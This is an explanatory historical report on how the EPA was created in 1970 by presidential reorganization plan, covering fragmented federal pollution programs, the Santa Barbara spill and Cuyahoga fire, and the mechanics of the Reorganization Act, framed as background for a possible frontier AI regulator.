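# How the EPA was built by reorganization plan in 1970, and whether a frontier AI regulator could be built the same way

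## Federal pollution control before 1970, and the legal terms needed to follow its reorganization

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assembled from existing offices. On July 9, 1970, President Richard Nixon sent Congress a reorganization plan, which is a president's proposal, made under a special statute, to move, merge or abolish parts of the executive branch. Neither chamber of Congress voted it down, and it took effect on December 2. Pollution programs from several departments and commissions then moved to the new agency, along with their legal powers. Congress wrote no founding law for the EPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). People now ask whether a president could likewise build a regulator for frontier AI from powers that federal agencies already hold. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose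 AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them.

### Who did what in 1969

In 1969 no single federal office was responsible for all pollution. The Department of the Interior handled most water pollution work through its Federal Water Pollution Control Administration, which did research, reviewed the states' water quality standards and gave cities money for sewage treatment plants. An earlier reorganization plan had moved the program to Interior from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) in 1966, officially to put all federal water work in one place. *The Evolution of Water Pollution Control in the United States* (Andreen 2003) adds that Interior Secretary Stewart Udall may also have wanted the political influence in eastern and midwestern cities that came with the construction grants. Water work remained divided even after the move, because HEW kept a Bureau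 of Water Hygiene to study the health effects of water pollution.

HEW kept responsibility for air pollution control, under the National Air Pollution Control Administration, and for solid waste, under a bureau in its Environmental Control Administration. HEW had formed the Environmental Control Administration in 1968 from parts of the Public Health Service that were too small or too specialized to go elsewhere.

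Responsibility for pesticides was the most divided. The Department of Agriculture registered them for use. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HEW, set limits on the residues that could remain in food. Interior studied their effects on fish and wildlife. Agriculture relied on HEW and Interior for safety information under an interagency agreement. It also had its own interest in the products it registered because, as Nixon (1970) pointed out in *Special Message to the Congress About Reorganization Plans*, it ran large pest control programs that used them.

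The Atomic Energy Commission licensed civilian nuclear facilities and set limits on the radioactive material they could release. It based those limits largely on broad guidelines from the Federal Radiation Council, a separate body that advised the president.

Nixon had appointed a council under the businessman Roy Ash to advise on government organization. In April 1970, the council collected figures on most of these programs (Ash Council, 1970).

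| Program | Home | Estimated spending, fiscal year 1970 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water pollution control | Interior | $258.0 million | 2,290 |
| Air pollution control | HEW | $81.4 million | 1,020 |
| Environmental Control Administration (solid waste, water hygiene, radiological health and two other bureaus) | HEW | $51.4 million | 1,865 |
| Pesticide registration | Agriculture | $4.3 million | 286 |
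| Pesticide research and residue limits | HEW (Food and Drug Administration) | $3.5 million | 82 |
| Radiation emission standards | Atomic Energy Commission | $0.5 million | 20 |

The six rows total about $399 million and 5,563 people. Water programs received nearly two-thirds of the money. Twenty people handled the standards for radioactive emissions.

This division mostly followed the medium the pollution entered, but pollution does not stay in one medium. The Ash Council described a single source that sends smoke into the air, solid waste onto the land and chemicals into a river. If its owner cleans the smoke, the captured material can become solid waste that needs disposal. In 1969 the air and solid waste offices in HEW and the water office in Interior would each have handled part of this problem. Nixon set up a cabinet-level council in May 1969 to coordinate environmental work. According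 to *The Guardian* (1992), EPA's history of its origins, opponents dismissed the council as ceremonial. The Congressional Research Service finds that the agencies had no formal process for coordinating.

### The laws, and what they left to the states

The basic water law was the Water Pollution Control Act of 1948, which Congress amended several times over the next two decades. The act left the main responsibility with the states. The federal government could sue a polluter only if pollution from one state endangered the health or welfare of people in another. The definition of interstate waters was so narrow that it excluded about 22,000 of the country's estimated 26,000 water bodies. Before suing, officials had to give the polluter two notices, hold a public hearing, allow time to comply and obtain the consent of the state where the pollution started. Andreen reports that the government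 never used this procedure before Congress changed it in 1956.

The 1956 amendments took away the polluting state's veto but added another step, a conference between federal and state officials. They also replaced the 1948 act's loans for sewage plants with a much larger program of grants. The Water Quality Act of 1965 required every state to adopt water quality standards for its interstate waters and submit them for federal approval. If a state failed to produce acceptable standards, the federal government could write them.

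A standard of this kind states how clean a stretch of river must be, but not how much any one factory may discharge. To win a case, the government had to show which discharger had made the river fall short, and it had almost no data on what industry was discharging. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act* counts this difficulty among the reasons Congress rewrote the law in 1972. The results were poor. Federal officials called 51 enforcement conferences between 1956 and 1971, and only one case reached court. At the end of 1970, only 29 states had fully approved standards.

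Air law came later and followed a similar pattern. The Congressional Research Service (2007) lists seven federal acts on air pollution from 1955 to 1967, ending with the Air Quality Act. Under that act, HEW marked out air quality control regions around the main industrial and metropolitan areas. The states in each region set air quality standards and wrote plans for meeting them, and HEW approved or rejected both. According to a summary of the bill in the Congressional Record, HEW could issue standards where a state's were missing or inadequate, and if a state failed to enforce its standards, HEW could give 180 days' notice and then ask the Attorney General to sue.

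In February 1970, President Nixon criticized this arrangement in his *Special Message to the Congress on Environmental Quality* (Nixon 1970). He said that drawing up the regions took too long, that neighboring states proposed inconsistent standards, and that the program could not control pollution outside the regions. He also said that without federal standards, a state with strict controls would have a harder time attracting industry than a more permissive one.

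Cars were an exception to state control. The federal government had limited their emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons since the 1968 model year, although it tested only prototypes that manufacturers submitted voluntarily.

The other programs rested on shorter laws:

- The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 was the basis for pesticide registration, a federal task that the Department of Agriculture carried out.
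- The Solid Waste Disposal Act of 1965 paid for research and development, while the collection and disposal of waste remained largely a municipal job.
- The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 was the basis for the Atomic Energy Commission's authority over civilian nuclear facilities, which it enforced through licenses.

A program's size therefore had little to do with how much power federal officials had. The water and air programs had most of the money and staff, but their officials mainly approved state standards and provided advice and funding. Federal officials had more direct control over private firms in a few narrower fields, such as pesticides, new cars and nuclear plants.

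Section 13 of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which belonged to none of the pollution programs, prohibited discharging refuse into navigable waters without a permit from the Army. For decades the Army Corps of Engineers applied it only to material that could obstruct ships. The Supreme Court read it more broadly in two cases in the 1960s, and government lawyers noticed that it did not require a conference, long notice or proof of harm to health. They brought 66 actions under it between October 1969 and April 1970. The water pollution administration was dismayed and saw the suits as a way around its own statute.

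### How an agency gets its power

A US agency can do only what the law allows, and it needs money from Congress to do it. The 1948 water act is a small example of how legal authority and funding work together.

President Harry Truman signed the act on June 30, 1948. It allowed the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, to investigate a pollution problem and suggest solutions if a state asked for help. This power is an example of a function, which is a power or duty that a law gives to an official or agency. The act also authorized up to $22.5 million a year in loans for sewage treatment plants, but an authorization only sets a ceiling. Officials could spend nothing until Congress also passed an appropriation, which is a law releasing money for a stated purpose. The annual appropriation was $3 million in 1950 and had dropped below $1 million by 1955, partly because of the Korean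 War. The Surgeon General therefore had the same legal power in 1955 but could do less with it.

A function can also move from one official to another. In 1961 Congress moved responsibility for the water program from the Surgeon General to the Secretary of HEW. The 1966 reorganization plan moved it to the Secretary of the Interior. *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* then transferred to the head of the EPA the functions "vested by law in the Secretary of the Interior" that the water administration carried out. Congress had changed the water laws repeatedly over those years, but neither plan rewrote them. Each new official received the powers as the statutes then stood, including their limits.

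Many agencies also have an organic statute, a law that founds the agency and sets out its mission, structure and general powers. For example, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 created the Council on Environmental Quality, a three-member body that advises the president, and listed its duties. EPA has no organic statute. Its powers came from separate laws, each written for some other official to carry out.

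Americans use the word "independent" for two kinds of federal agency. An independent executive agency is outside the cabinet departments, but its head answers to the president. EPA is an agency of this kind, with an Administrator whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and who does not report to a cabinet secretary. An independent regulatory commission, such as the Federal Trade Commission, is a multi-member regulator that Congress partly insulated from presidential control, usually by giving its members fixed, overlapping terms.

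Nixon asked for "a strong, independent agency" in July 1970 while explaining why no existing department should set the standards. He was not proposing independence from the White House. Andreen notes that the White House staff expected a single pollution agency to give the executive branch more control.

### Timeline, January 1969 to December 1970

Most of these dates come from the Congressional Research Service and from EPA's history of its origins.

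- **January 1969:** Nixon takes office. An offshore oil well blows out near Santa Barbara, California.
- **May 1969:** Nixon sets up a cabinet-level Environmental Quality Council and a citizens' advisory committee.
- **June 1969:** The Cuyahoga River catches fire in Cleveland, Ohio.
- **November 1969:** The White House tells the Ash Council to study whether one agency should hold all federal environmental work.
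- **January 1, 1970:** Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act.
- **February 10, 1970:** Nixon sends Congress a 37-point message on the environment.
- **April 22, 1970:** Millions of people take part in the first Earth Day.
- **April 29, 1970:** The Ash Council recommends a new, independent pollution agency.
- **July 9, 1970:** Nixon sends Reorganization Plan No. 3 to Congress.
- **July 22 to August 4, 1970:** Subcommittees of the House and Senate hold hearings on the plan.
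- **September 28, 1970:** The House rejects a resolution that would have blocked the plan.
- **November 6, 1970:** Nixon announces that he will nominate William Ruckelshaus, an assistant attorney general, as EPA's first Administrator.
- **December 2, 1970:** The plan takes effect, and the Senate confirms Ruckelshaus.
- **December 4, 1970:** Ruckelshaus takes the oath of office, and an internal order lays out the agency's first offices.
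- **December 31, 1970:** Nixon signs the Clean Air Amendments of 1970.

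## Whether the Santa Barbara oil spill and the Cuyahoga River fire produced the EPA

Popular accounts of the EPA often start with two accidents in 1969, the Santa Barbara oil spill and the Cuyahoga River fire. The reference publisher EBSCO lists both among the events that helped create public demand for action. *Fables of the Cuyahoga* (Adler, 2002) quotes a 2000 report in which EPA called the fire one of the "seminal events" behind its own creation. The case for the spill is stronger than the one for the fire, and both depend on what else was happening at the time.

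### The oil spill

On the morning of January 28, 1969, Union Oil was pulling pipe out of a 3,500-foot well on Platform A, about five and a half miles from Santa Barbara. The crew pumped in too little drilling mud to offset the change in pressure. Pressure rose in the well, and an emergency attempt to cap it raised the pressure further. Gas then split the casing (the lining that reinforces a well) and cracked the sea floor around it. According to *The Santa Barbara Oil Spill* (Clarke and Hemphill, 2002), the US Geological Survey, part of the Interior Department, had given Union Oil a waiver to use a shorter casing than federal standards required.

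About three million gallons of oil escaped in the eleven days workers needed to bring the well under control. More oil leaked through faults in the sea floor for the rest of the year, and the total reached 100,000 barrels (4.2 million gallons) by December, according to *Santa Barbara Well blowout; Santa Barbara, California*, an incident record from NOAA, the federal ocean agency. The oil affected 800 square miles of ocean and coated 35 miles of coast, in places six inches deep. Rescuers counted 3,600 dead seabirds.

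Clarke and Hemphill call the spill's ecological impact catastrophic, but NOAA describes the environmental effects as relatively minimal and the economic losses as extensive. Commercial fishing in the area stopped from February until April.

The three national television networks sent 50 reporters to cover the spill, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Oil Spill Kicked Off Anti-Pollution Era* (2019). Union Oil's president, Fred Hartley, made the coverage worse for the company by saying, "I am amazed at the publicity for the loss of a few birds."

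The federal government responded quickly, mostly with measures on offshore oil. Walter Hickel had been Secretary of the Interior for six days when the first report reached him. He wanted to stop all other drilling off Santa Barbara but was unsure he had the authority, so he asked the Attorney General, who thought Hickel had it. Hickel then ordered five companies to stop drilling and production from February 7, according to the Consortium Library's *Santa Barbara Oil Spill* (2014), which draws on his papers. The order lasted until April 1, and Interior decided lease by lease which companies could resume.

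On February 11, Nixon said in *Statement on Coastal Oil Pollution at Santa Barbara, California* (1969) that some Interior officials had been right to doubt the drilling rules and the decision to drill there at all. Interior began the first complete review of its offshore regulations since 1954, according to *The new federal OCS regulations in the light of Santa Barbara* (1969). The revised rules made oil companies liable for the whole cost of cleaning up a spill, according to the federal offshore energy bureau, BOEM (1974). In June 1970, a month before the EPA plan, Nixon's *Special Message to the Congress Urging Legislation To Avoid Further Pollution* (1970) asked for a law on the Santa Barbara Channel.

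None of these measures needed a new agency. Offshore leasing and drilling rules did not move to the EPA in December 1970, though they would have been an obvious choice if the spill had directly shaped the reorganization.

There is better evidence for an indirect effect. Nixon visited the beach on March 21, 1969. In *Remarks Following Inspection of Oil Damage at Santa Barbara Beach*, Nixon (1969) said the spill had "touched the conscience of the American people" and spoke of a new cabinet group that would look at the environment as a whole. This group became the Environmental Quality Council, and the Ash Council's study of a single agency followed in November. The Environmental Law Institute reports that John Quarles, a senior official in the EPA's early years, wrote that Nixon responded to the spill by starting a White House campaign against pollution. Quarles was well placed to know what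 officials believed, and his account fits the sequence of events. However, he wrote it afterwards, and it does not separate the effect of the spill from that of the other pressures on Nixon during those months.

### The river fire

The Cleveland fire was much smaller. Shortly before noon on June 22, 1969, oil and debris on the Cuyahoga caught fire beneath two railroad trestles. Firefighters had it under control within 30 minutes, and it caused about $50,000 in damage. One Cleveland newspaper gave it five paragraphs on an inside page, and the other ran a captioned photograph of the damaged track. No photographer or television crew arrived in time to record the flames.

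The river had burned at least nine times before, according to the historians Stradling and Stradling in *Perceptions of the Burning River* (2008). The table gives their figures and Adler's for some of the better documented fires.

| Year | What burned | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Three dry docks, five tugs and a yacht | Five men killed |
| 1936 | Piers of a railroad bridge | One worker slightly burned, rail line closed |
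| 1948 | Parts of two bridges and a bundle of power cables | $100,000 |
| 1952 | A shipyard and three tugs | $500,000 to $1.5 million |
| 1969 | Two railroad trestles | $50,000 |

The fire became national news on August 1, when *Time* magazine ran a short article on polluted city rivers with a photograph of a boat surrounded by flames. The photograph was from the 1952 fire, but *Time* did not tell its readers so. Stradling and Stradling could not establish whether the editors made a mistake or chose the older picture because it was more striking. Either way, readers could easily conclude that the river had become so dirty that it burst into flames for the first time.

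Adler, a law professor, uses this history to question the usual story, in which state and local governments neglected the river until the federal government stepped in. In November 1968, Cleveland's voters had approved a $100 million bond issue to clean up the river, by two to one. The city spent about $30 million on waste treatment works between 1967 and 1970. Over the same period Ohio contributed less than $1 million, and Cleveland's mayor testified that the federal government had given nothing for the Cuyahoga. Ohio's discharge permits also shielded factories along the river from some lawsuits by the city. Adler's later essay, *The Fable of Federal Environmental Regulation* (2004), concludes that the fire was not clear evidence of a need for federal regulation.

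Stradling and Stradling agree that the river had improved since the mid-1950s, and they consider the falling number of fires better evidence of this than the small size of the last one. But the work the bond was to pay for had barely begun by June 1969, and it would not have stopped factories that emptied waste straight into the river instead of the city's sewers. Adler also concedes that local action had a limit, because a city that reduced its pollution of Lake Erie could not be sure that other cities on the lake would do the same.

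This dispute is mainly about whether federal regulation was justified, and it does not settle whether the fire helped bring that regulation about. A small fire can have a large political effect if people see it as a sign of something bigger, even if the city is already cleaning up. Adler similarly says the fire came when Americans were becoming worried about the environment and were looking for symbols.

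Timing is a more serious problem for the claim that the fire led to the EPA. Nixon had set up his cabinet council three weeks before the fire. Hundreds of people wrote to Cleveland's mayor, Carl Stokes, about the environment in the months after the fire, and many more wrote around Earth Day in April 1970. Stradling and Stradling read these letters and found that almost none of the Earth Day letters mentioned the fire. People in and around Cleveland were more worried about dirty air and Lake Erie. *National Geographic* featured the river in December 1970, the month the EPA opened. Most of the retellings that made the fire famous came later, including Randy Newman's song "Burn On" in 1972.

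A fire on the Cuyahoga in 1952 did at least ten times as much damage as the 1969 fire, but it received almost no attention outside Cleveland, and local newspapers treated it as a threat to shipping and insurance rates. The 1969 fire became a national symbol even though the river was, if anything, cleaner by then, so public attitudes must have changed. Stradling and Stradling think they changed partly because industry had declined and fewer people's wages depended on the factories beside the river. The reaction to the 1969 fire is therefore better evidence that public concern had already grown than that the fire created it.

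### What political scientists mean by a focusing event

Political scientists call an accident that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda a "focusing event." John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach decision makers, and used it for a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. In his theory, such an event is rarely enough to change policy. Change is most likely when attention to a problem coincides with an available solution and a favorable political climate, which he called a window of opportunity.

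Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set it out, a potential focusing event must meet these conditions:

- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible in future.
- The harm falls on a particular place or community.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

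Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention they will attract.

The Santa Barbara spill meets every condition for a focusing event, but the Cuyahoga fire does not, because fires on that river were not rare and most of the country heard about this one from a magazine nearly six weeks later. The fire fits the second of Kingdon's original meanings of the term, a symbol that catches on. Kingdon thought that symbols reinforced a concern people already had and were not the prime mover. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, suggests dropping symbols from the definition for this reason, but notes that large events often become symbols over time.

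An event can meet the definition without having changed policy. DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters do not produce the mobilization that changes an agenda, and that a single event seldom opens a window for policy change without earlier experience of the same problem. Birkland argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but cannot create a new policy on its own. On this view, the spill could have helped create the EPA only if concern about pollution was already rising and someone had a proposal ready.

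### Concern that was already rising

Polls show that concern about pollution grew very quickly in the second half of the 1960s. In 1965 Gallup asked people which three of ten national problems the government should concentrate on, and only 17% chose air and water pollution. When Gallup repeated the question in late April 1970, 53% did, according to the magazine Resources, and pollution ranked second, behind crime. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, gives separate figures in its *Introduction* to Earth Day's thirtieth anniversary. The share of people who thought air pollution was a serious problem rose from 28% in 1965 to 69% in 1969, and the share who thought water pollution was rose from 35% to 74%.

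Neither comparison shows how much of the rise came before the Santa Barbara spill, and the 1970 poll took place just after Earth Day, when the subject was unusually prominent. But there is some earlier evidence from a 1967 survey commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. According to Climate Files' *1967 API Public Opinion Survey on Air and Water Pollution*, 75% of people wanted carmakers to install pollution controls even if cars cost more. A Harris poll a little earlier had found a majority against paying higher prices or taxes to clean up the environment. The questions were different, so the two results don't measure change, but by 1967 many people were prepared to accept a cost.

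EPA traces public concern about the environment to suburban growth, worry about radioactive fallout, and Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*. The agency's 1992 history of its origins mentions neither the Santa Barbara spill nor the Cuyahoga fire. An earlier retrospective, EPA (1990), cites the fire as an example of the problems that raised public awareness in the 1960s.

Politicians were slower to notice. Whitaker (1988), who joined the White House as an aide in January 1969, recalls in *Earth Day Recollections* that it was "totally unprepared for the tidal wave of public opinion" on the environment. Neither Nixon nor his opponent, Hubert Humphrey, had paid the subject much attention in the 1968 campaign, and Whitaker thought Humphrey would have faced the same pressure if he had won. This is one man's memory, 18 years after the EPA opened, but it suggests that the administration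 was reacting to a national change in opinion rather than carrying out an environmental program it had already planned.

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in late 1969, before the administration had settled on an agency, and Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. The act required federal agencies to report the likely environmental effects of their projects in environmental impact statements. Clarke and Hemphill list it among the results of the Santa Barbara spill and say it led the way to the EPA. The second claim is doubtful, because the White House had already asked the Ash Council in November 1969 to study a single agency. The act did give officials a new argument about how to organize the work, as the dispute over Senator Muskie's proposal would show.

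Earth Day followed on April 22. In New York the mayor closed part of Fifth Avenue to traffic for two hours, and more than 100,000 people went to the events at Union Square. Congress suspended business because most of its members felt they had to appear before their constituents. Nixon kept to his normal schedule. The Ash Council recommended a new agency one week later. Earth Day is more likely to have made that recommendation difficult to ignore than to have prompted it, because the council's study had been under way for five months and, according to EPA, by April Ash had given up his earlier preference for a larger department.

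### Nixon's rivalry with Muskie

Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, a likely Democratic candidate for president in 1972, was proposing an independent pollution control agency in early 1970. Nixon's staff expected Muskie to use Earth Day to attack the administration. They also saw a chance to win votes, according to the historian J. Brooks Flippen, whom the Federal Highway Administration quotes. Environmental concern appeared especially strong in states that could decide the next election, such as California, New York and Florida.

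Nixon had little enthusiasm for environmental policy. His adviser John Ehrlichman recalled Nixon's "instinctive distrust" of the subject, and Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that Nixon told Ehrlichman to "keep me out of trouble on environmental issues." Wanting to avoid trouble gave Nixon good reason not to let a rival appear more serious about pollution.

One surviving document connects the rivalry to the design of the new agency. Officials at HEW, the health department that ran the air program, drafted a *Discussion Outline for Use with Roy Ash, Russell Train & John Whitaker*. Train chaired the new Council on Environmental Quality. The draft is undated, but it cites an executive order of March 5, 1970, and is filed beside a memo of April 1, so it was probably written around then. At that point the Ash Council still preferred a single department for pollution control,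 energy, minerals, water and land. HEW opposed this, and its officials planned to tell Ash that Nixon "will look bad to the public" if he proposed such a department, particularly compared with Muskie.

The warning matters because it is about the form of the new body. Muskie's proposal put pressure on Nixon to act soon, and it also made a single large department look like a worse option. The officials also used the National Environmental Policy Act to argue against such a department. They argued that the act intended compromises between pollution control and other goals to happen in public, and that a single large department would settle them internally.

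The document should be read with caution. HEW was defending its own interests, and a later paper in the same file says that HEW would have preferred to take all the environmental programs itself, with the EPA as its "strong second choice." The point about Muskie comes at the end of the *Discussion Outline*, under "Other Points," after several pages on health and on conflicts with resource development. The draft shows that officials thought a comparison with Muskie was worth raising with the people who would advise the president, but it doesn't show that Ash or Nixon accepted the argument.

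### What public pressure explains

Public pressure is a good explanation for why Nixon acted on pollution and why he acted quickly. The White House asked for a study in November 1969, and the EPA opened 13 months later. People who helped set up the agency remember this pressure, and one of them, in the EPA Alumni Association's *Behind the Scenes at the Creation of EPA*, mentions rivers catching fire and says it was no surprise that Nixon agreed to the proposal. The spill probably added to the pressure from early 1969. The fire may have added to it after *Time* covered it, but there is little sign of that in writing from the time.

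Pressure does much less to explain the choice of an independent agency. The *Discussion Outline* lists three options that the Ash Council was considering in the spring of 1970: the single large department, a pair of departments for pollution control and natural resources, and putting all pollution control in HEW. None of these was an independent agency, and Nixon could have presented any of them as a response to Santa Barbara or Earth Day. Muskie's proposal was a reason to avoid the large department, but a separate department for pollution control would have answered Muskie just as well. The Ash Council made its final choice largely on organizational grounds, such as the way pollution moves between air, water and land.

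The public also seems to have cared more about pollution than about which office dealt with it. According to EPA, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* covered its opening only in brief articles on inside pages. Accidents such as oil spills, like the AI incidents of 2026, can make government action more likely without settling who should act or under what law.

Nixon could have responded to the pressure by asking Congress to create the EPA through an ordinary law. The same concern led Congress to pass the National Environmental Policy Act and the Clean Air Amendments that way. Nixon was able to send a reorganization plan instead because Congress had already given presidents that power, for reasons unrelated to pollution.

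## What a reorganization plan was and how it took effect without a vote to approve it

Nixon used a power granted by the *Reorganization Act of 1949*, which Congress had amended and renewed several times by 1970, most recently in 1969. The act was then codified in chapter 9 of title 5 of the United States Code. A president's plan became law after a waiting period unless the House or the Senate voted against it, so a plan could become law without any vote if nobody objected.

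### The procedure in 1970

A plan went through five steps:

1. The president examined how the executive branch was organized and found that a change was necessary for one or more of six purposes in the act. These included better execution of the laws, lower spending and less overlap between agencies.
2. The president sent the plan to both chambers on the same day, while they were in session. An accompanying message declared the finding and, so far as practicable, itemized the expected savings.
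3. A waiting period of 60 calendar days began. Days on which either chamber was away on a recess of more than three days did not count.
4. During the waiting period, any member could introduce a resolution stating that the chamber did not favor the plan.
5. If either chamber passed such a resolution, the plan failed. Otherwise it took effect when the period ended, or on a later date set in the plan.

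In his finding for the EPA, Nixon (1970, *Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 3 of 1970*) cited two of the six purposes in particular, better execution of the laws and greater efficiency. He expected the government to run more efficiently but said it was not practical to itemize any savings.

A single chamber could stop a plan by passing a resolution against it, a power lawyers call a one-house veto. The resolution did not go to the president, so he could not veto it.

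A committee could have protected a plan it liked by holding the resolution until the 60 days ran out. To prevent this, the act let a member who favored the resolution ask the full chamber, after ten days, to take it from the committee. Debate was limited to one hour on that request and ten hours on the resolution, which ruled out a filibuster in the Senate. The act also fixed the resolution's wording and barred amendments.

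In 1962, President John F. Kennedy failed to create a Department of Urban Affairs and Housing under these rules, according to the Congressional Record's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1962, Department of Urban Affairs and Housing*. The Senate refused to take the matter from its committee. The House then rejected the plan, so the Senate had nothing left to decide.

The table compares a plan with an ordinary bill.

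| | Ordinary bill | Reorganization plan in 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act for it to take effect | House, Senate and president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | The president |
| Who can block it | Either chamber, a committee that does not report it, or the president | Either chamber, by passing a resolution in time |
| Can Congress amend it? | Yes | No |
| What happens if Congress does nothing | The bill dies | The plan takes effect |

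The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) states that the burden of action rested with a plan's opponents. The president gained mainly because members might be absent or undecided, committees could not block a plan by ignoring it, and Congress had to accept or reject the plan as written. The number of votes needed mattered less, because if every member voted, a plan that survived in both chambers would also have had the votes to pass as a bill, apart from ties.

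### What a plan could and could not do

The act let a plan move, merge, coordinate or abolish functions, and abolish an agency that had no functions left. It did not list creating an agency, but it let a plan name an agency "resulting from a reorganization", such as the EPA, and provide for its head, whom the Senate would normally have to confirm.

A plan moved a function without changing the law that authorized it, as with the water program in 1966. Existing regulations and permits stayed in force. Unspent money could also move, but the new agency could spend it only on the purpose Congress had appropriated it for.

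The most important limit was that a plan could not authorize an agency to exercise any function "not expressly authorized by law" when the president sent the plan to Congress. Chet Holifield of California, who managed the House debate on the EPA plan, said a president could group functions "like moving checkers over on a checker board," according to the Congressional Record (1970). He correctly added that a plan could not expand functions. He also said it could not abolish them, but the 1949 act allowed that.

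In the same debate, Representative Durward Hall of Missouri asked whether the EPA would control the Defense Department official in charge of cleaning up pollution at military bases. John Erlenborn of Illinois, who managed the Republicans' debate time, said it would not. Under the limit, the plan could transfer only existing functions, so it could not give the EPA a new one over the military.

Several other limits applied in 1970:

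- A plan could not abolish an executive department, merge two departments, or transfer all of a department's functions.
- A plan could not create a new department. Congress had added this limit in 1964, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Reorganization Authority* (2001).
- A plan could not keep an agency or function alive past the date on which the law ended it, or lengthen an official's term beyond what the law provided.
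- The president had to send the plan before the authority itself expired.

Nixon could set up the EPA by plan because it was an agency, but a plan could not create a new cabinet department, so Congress would have had to pass a bill to create one for the environment.

A president who sent the EPA plan under today's code would face limits that did not exist in 1970. Congress added the rule that each plan keep to one subject in 1971, and in 1977 it barred plans from abolishing enforcement functions or statutory programs. The current sec. 905 also includes a limit on creating new agencies that appears in neither the 1949 nor the 1977 list.

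### Why Congress lent presidents this power

The idea came from Herbert Hoover. As Secretary of Commerce in the 1920s, he argued that presidents should be able to propose reorganizations to save money and improve efficiency, as long as Congress could object in some way. Congress gave him this power in June 1932, during the Depression. He did not use it until December, after he had lost the election, and the House rejected all 11 of his orders, partly because it thought he should not bind the next president.

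Hoover blamed the veto. The day before he left office, he signed a law that gave Franklin Roosevelt stronger reorganization power. Congress could block Roosevelt's plans only by passing a new law. The power expired after two years. Roosevelt asked for more power in 1937, and some senators linked the request to his plan to enlarge the Supreme Court. The House sent the bill back to committee in 1938, and Congress passed a much milder act the next year.

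Congress's practical reasons for giving presidents reorganization authority changed over time. In 1933 and 1939 it wanted to cut spending. In 1945 it also needed an orderly return to peacetime government, because Roosevelt had issued 135 executive orders on war agencies and the arrangements were due to lapse after the war. In 1949 it acted on the advice of a commission on government organization chaired by Herbert Hoover.

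The more general reason was that many members of Congress did not believe it could reorganize the government on its own. Comptroller General Lindsay Warren, a former congressman, told a House committee in 1945 that "Congress could sit in daily session here for the next hundred years" without doing so.

Congress kept changing how easily it could stop a plan. Under the 1939 act, both chambers had to vote against a plan to stop it. In 1940 the House voted against a plan that put the Civil Aeronautics Authority in the Commerce Department, but the plan took effect because the Senate did not agree. Representative Walter Judd used this case in 1945 to argue that one chamber's objection should be enough. Congress adopted that rule in 1949, but it also dropped the earlier acts' lists of exempt agencies, so presidents could reorganize more of the government.

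The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *Presidential Reorganization Authority*. It gives no count for the 1933 law, because Roosevelt's orders under it were not subject to review.

| Authority | What it took to stop a proposal | Submitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 act | One chamber | 11 | 11 |
| 1933 amendments | A new law | No count | No count |
| 1939 act | Both chambers | 5 | 0 |
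| 1945 act | Both chambers | 7 | 3 |
| 1949 act, with renewals to 1973 | One chamber | 93 | 19 |
| 1977 act, with renewal to 1981 | One chamber | 10 | 0 |

Congress rejected 19 plans under the 1949 act, about one in five, so presidents could not treat the waiting period as a formality. But 11 of the 19 were Truman's, and it rejected none of Nixon's eight.

Most plans made fairly small changes. Presidents also used them to build or reshape some large organizations:

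- In 1953 a plan by President Dwight Eisenhower created the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. A president could no longer create a department this way after 1964.
- In March 1970 Nixon sent the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 2 of 1970* (1970). It moved the powers of the Bureau of the Budget to the president and renamed the bureau the Office of Management and Budget. The change took effect on July 1, eight days before Nixon sent the EPA plan.
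- In 1978 a plan by President Jimmy Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

The 1977 act, which governed Carter's plans, required committee chairmen in both chambers to introduce a resolution against every plan. This made a plan much less likely to take effect without a vote. Carter sent Congress the last plan under any version of the reorganization authority in 1980.

### The EPA plan in Congress

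A House subcommittee chaired by John Blatnik of Minnesota held hearings on July 22 and 23 and August 4. *An Agency For The Environment*, a chapter of EPA's history, names Holifield as the subcommittee's chairman, but the House debate shows that Blatnik held that post. Holifield was acting chairman of the full Committee on Government Operations. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut heard witnesses on July 28 and 29. The printed hearings, the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Reorganization plans nos. 3 and 4 of 1970* (1970), run to September 1 because they also cover the plan for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

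Most witnesses supported the EPA plan, including Roy Ash and Russell Train. The Under Secretary of Agriculture backed it too, although his department would lose its pesticide work. Some farm organizations disagreed and wanted pesticide registration to stay in Agriculture.

The main opponent was Representative John Dingell of Michigan, who thought the plan did too little. It left out the water and sewer programs of the Departments of Agriculture and Housing and Urban Development, and environmental work in Defense and Transportation. Dingell also predicted that officials would spend more than a year, and probably at least two, choosing staff, reviewing policies and furnishing offices while almost no pollution work got done. He said he had seen similar delays when the water program moved to Interior in 1966.

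Blatnik shared some of these objections, though his own subcommittee had handled the plan. He complained that the plan omitted aircraft noise and oil spills, and that nobody had consulted the House members who had worked on pollution for years. He also expected confusion between the EPA and the Council on Environmental Quality. Blatnik, Dingell and two other members sponsored a bill to create a Department of Environmental Quality instead.

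H. R. Gross of Iowa worried instead that the plan would add another layer of well-paid officials. He recalled hearing similar promises of savings when Congress created the Defense Department.

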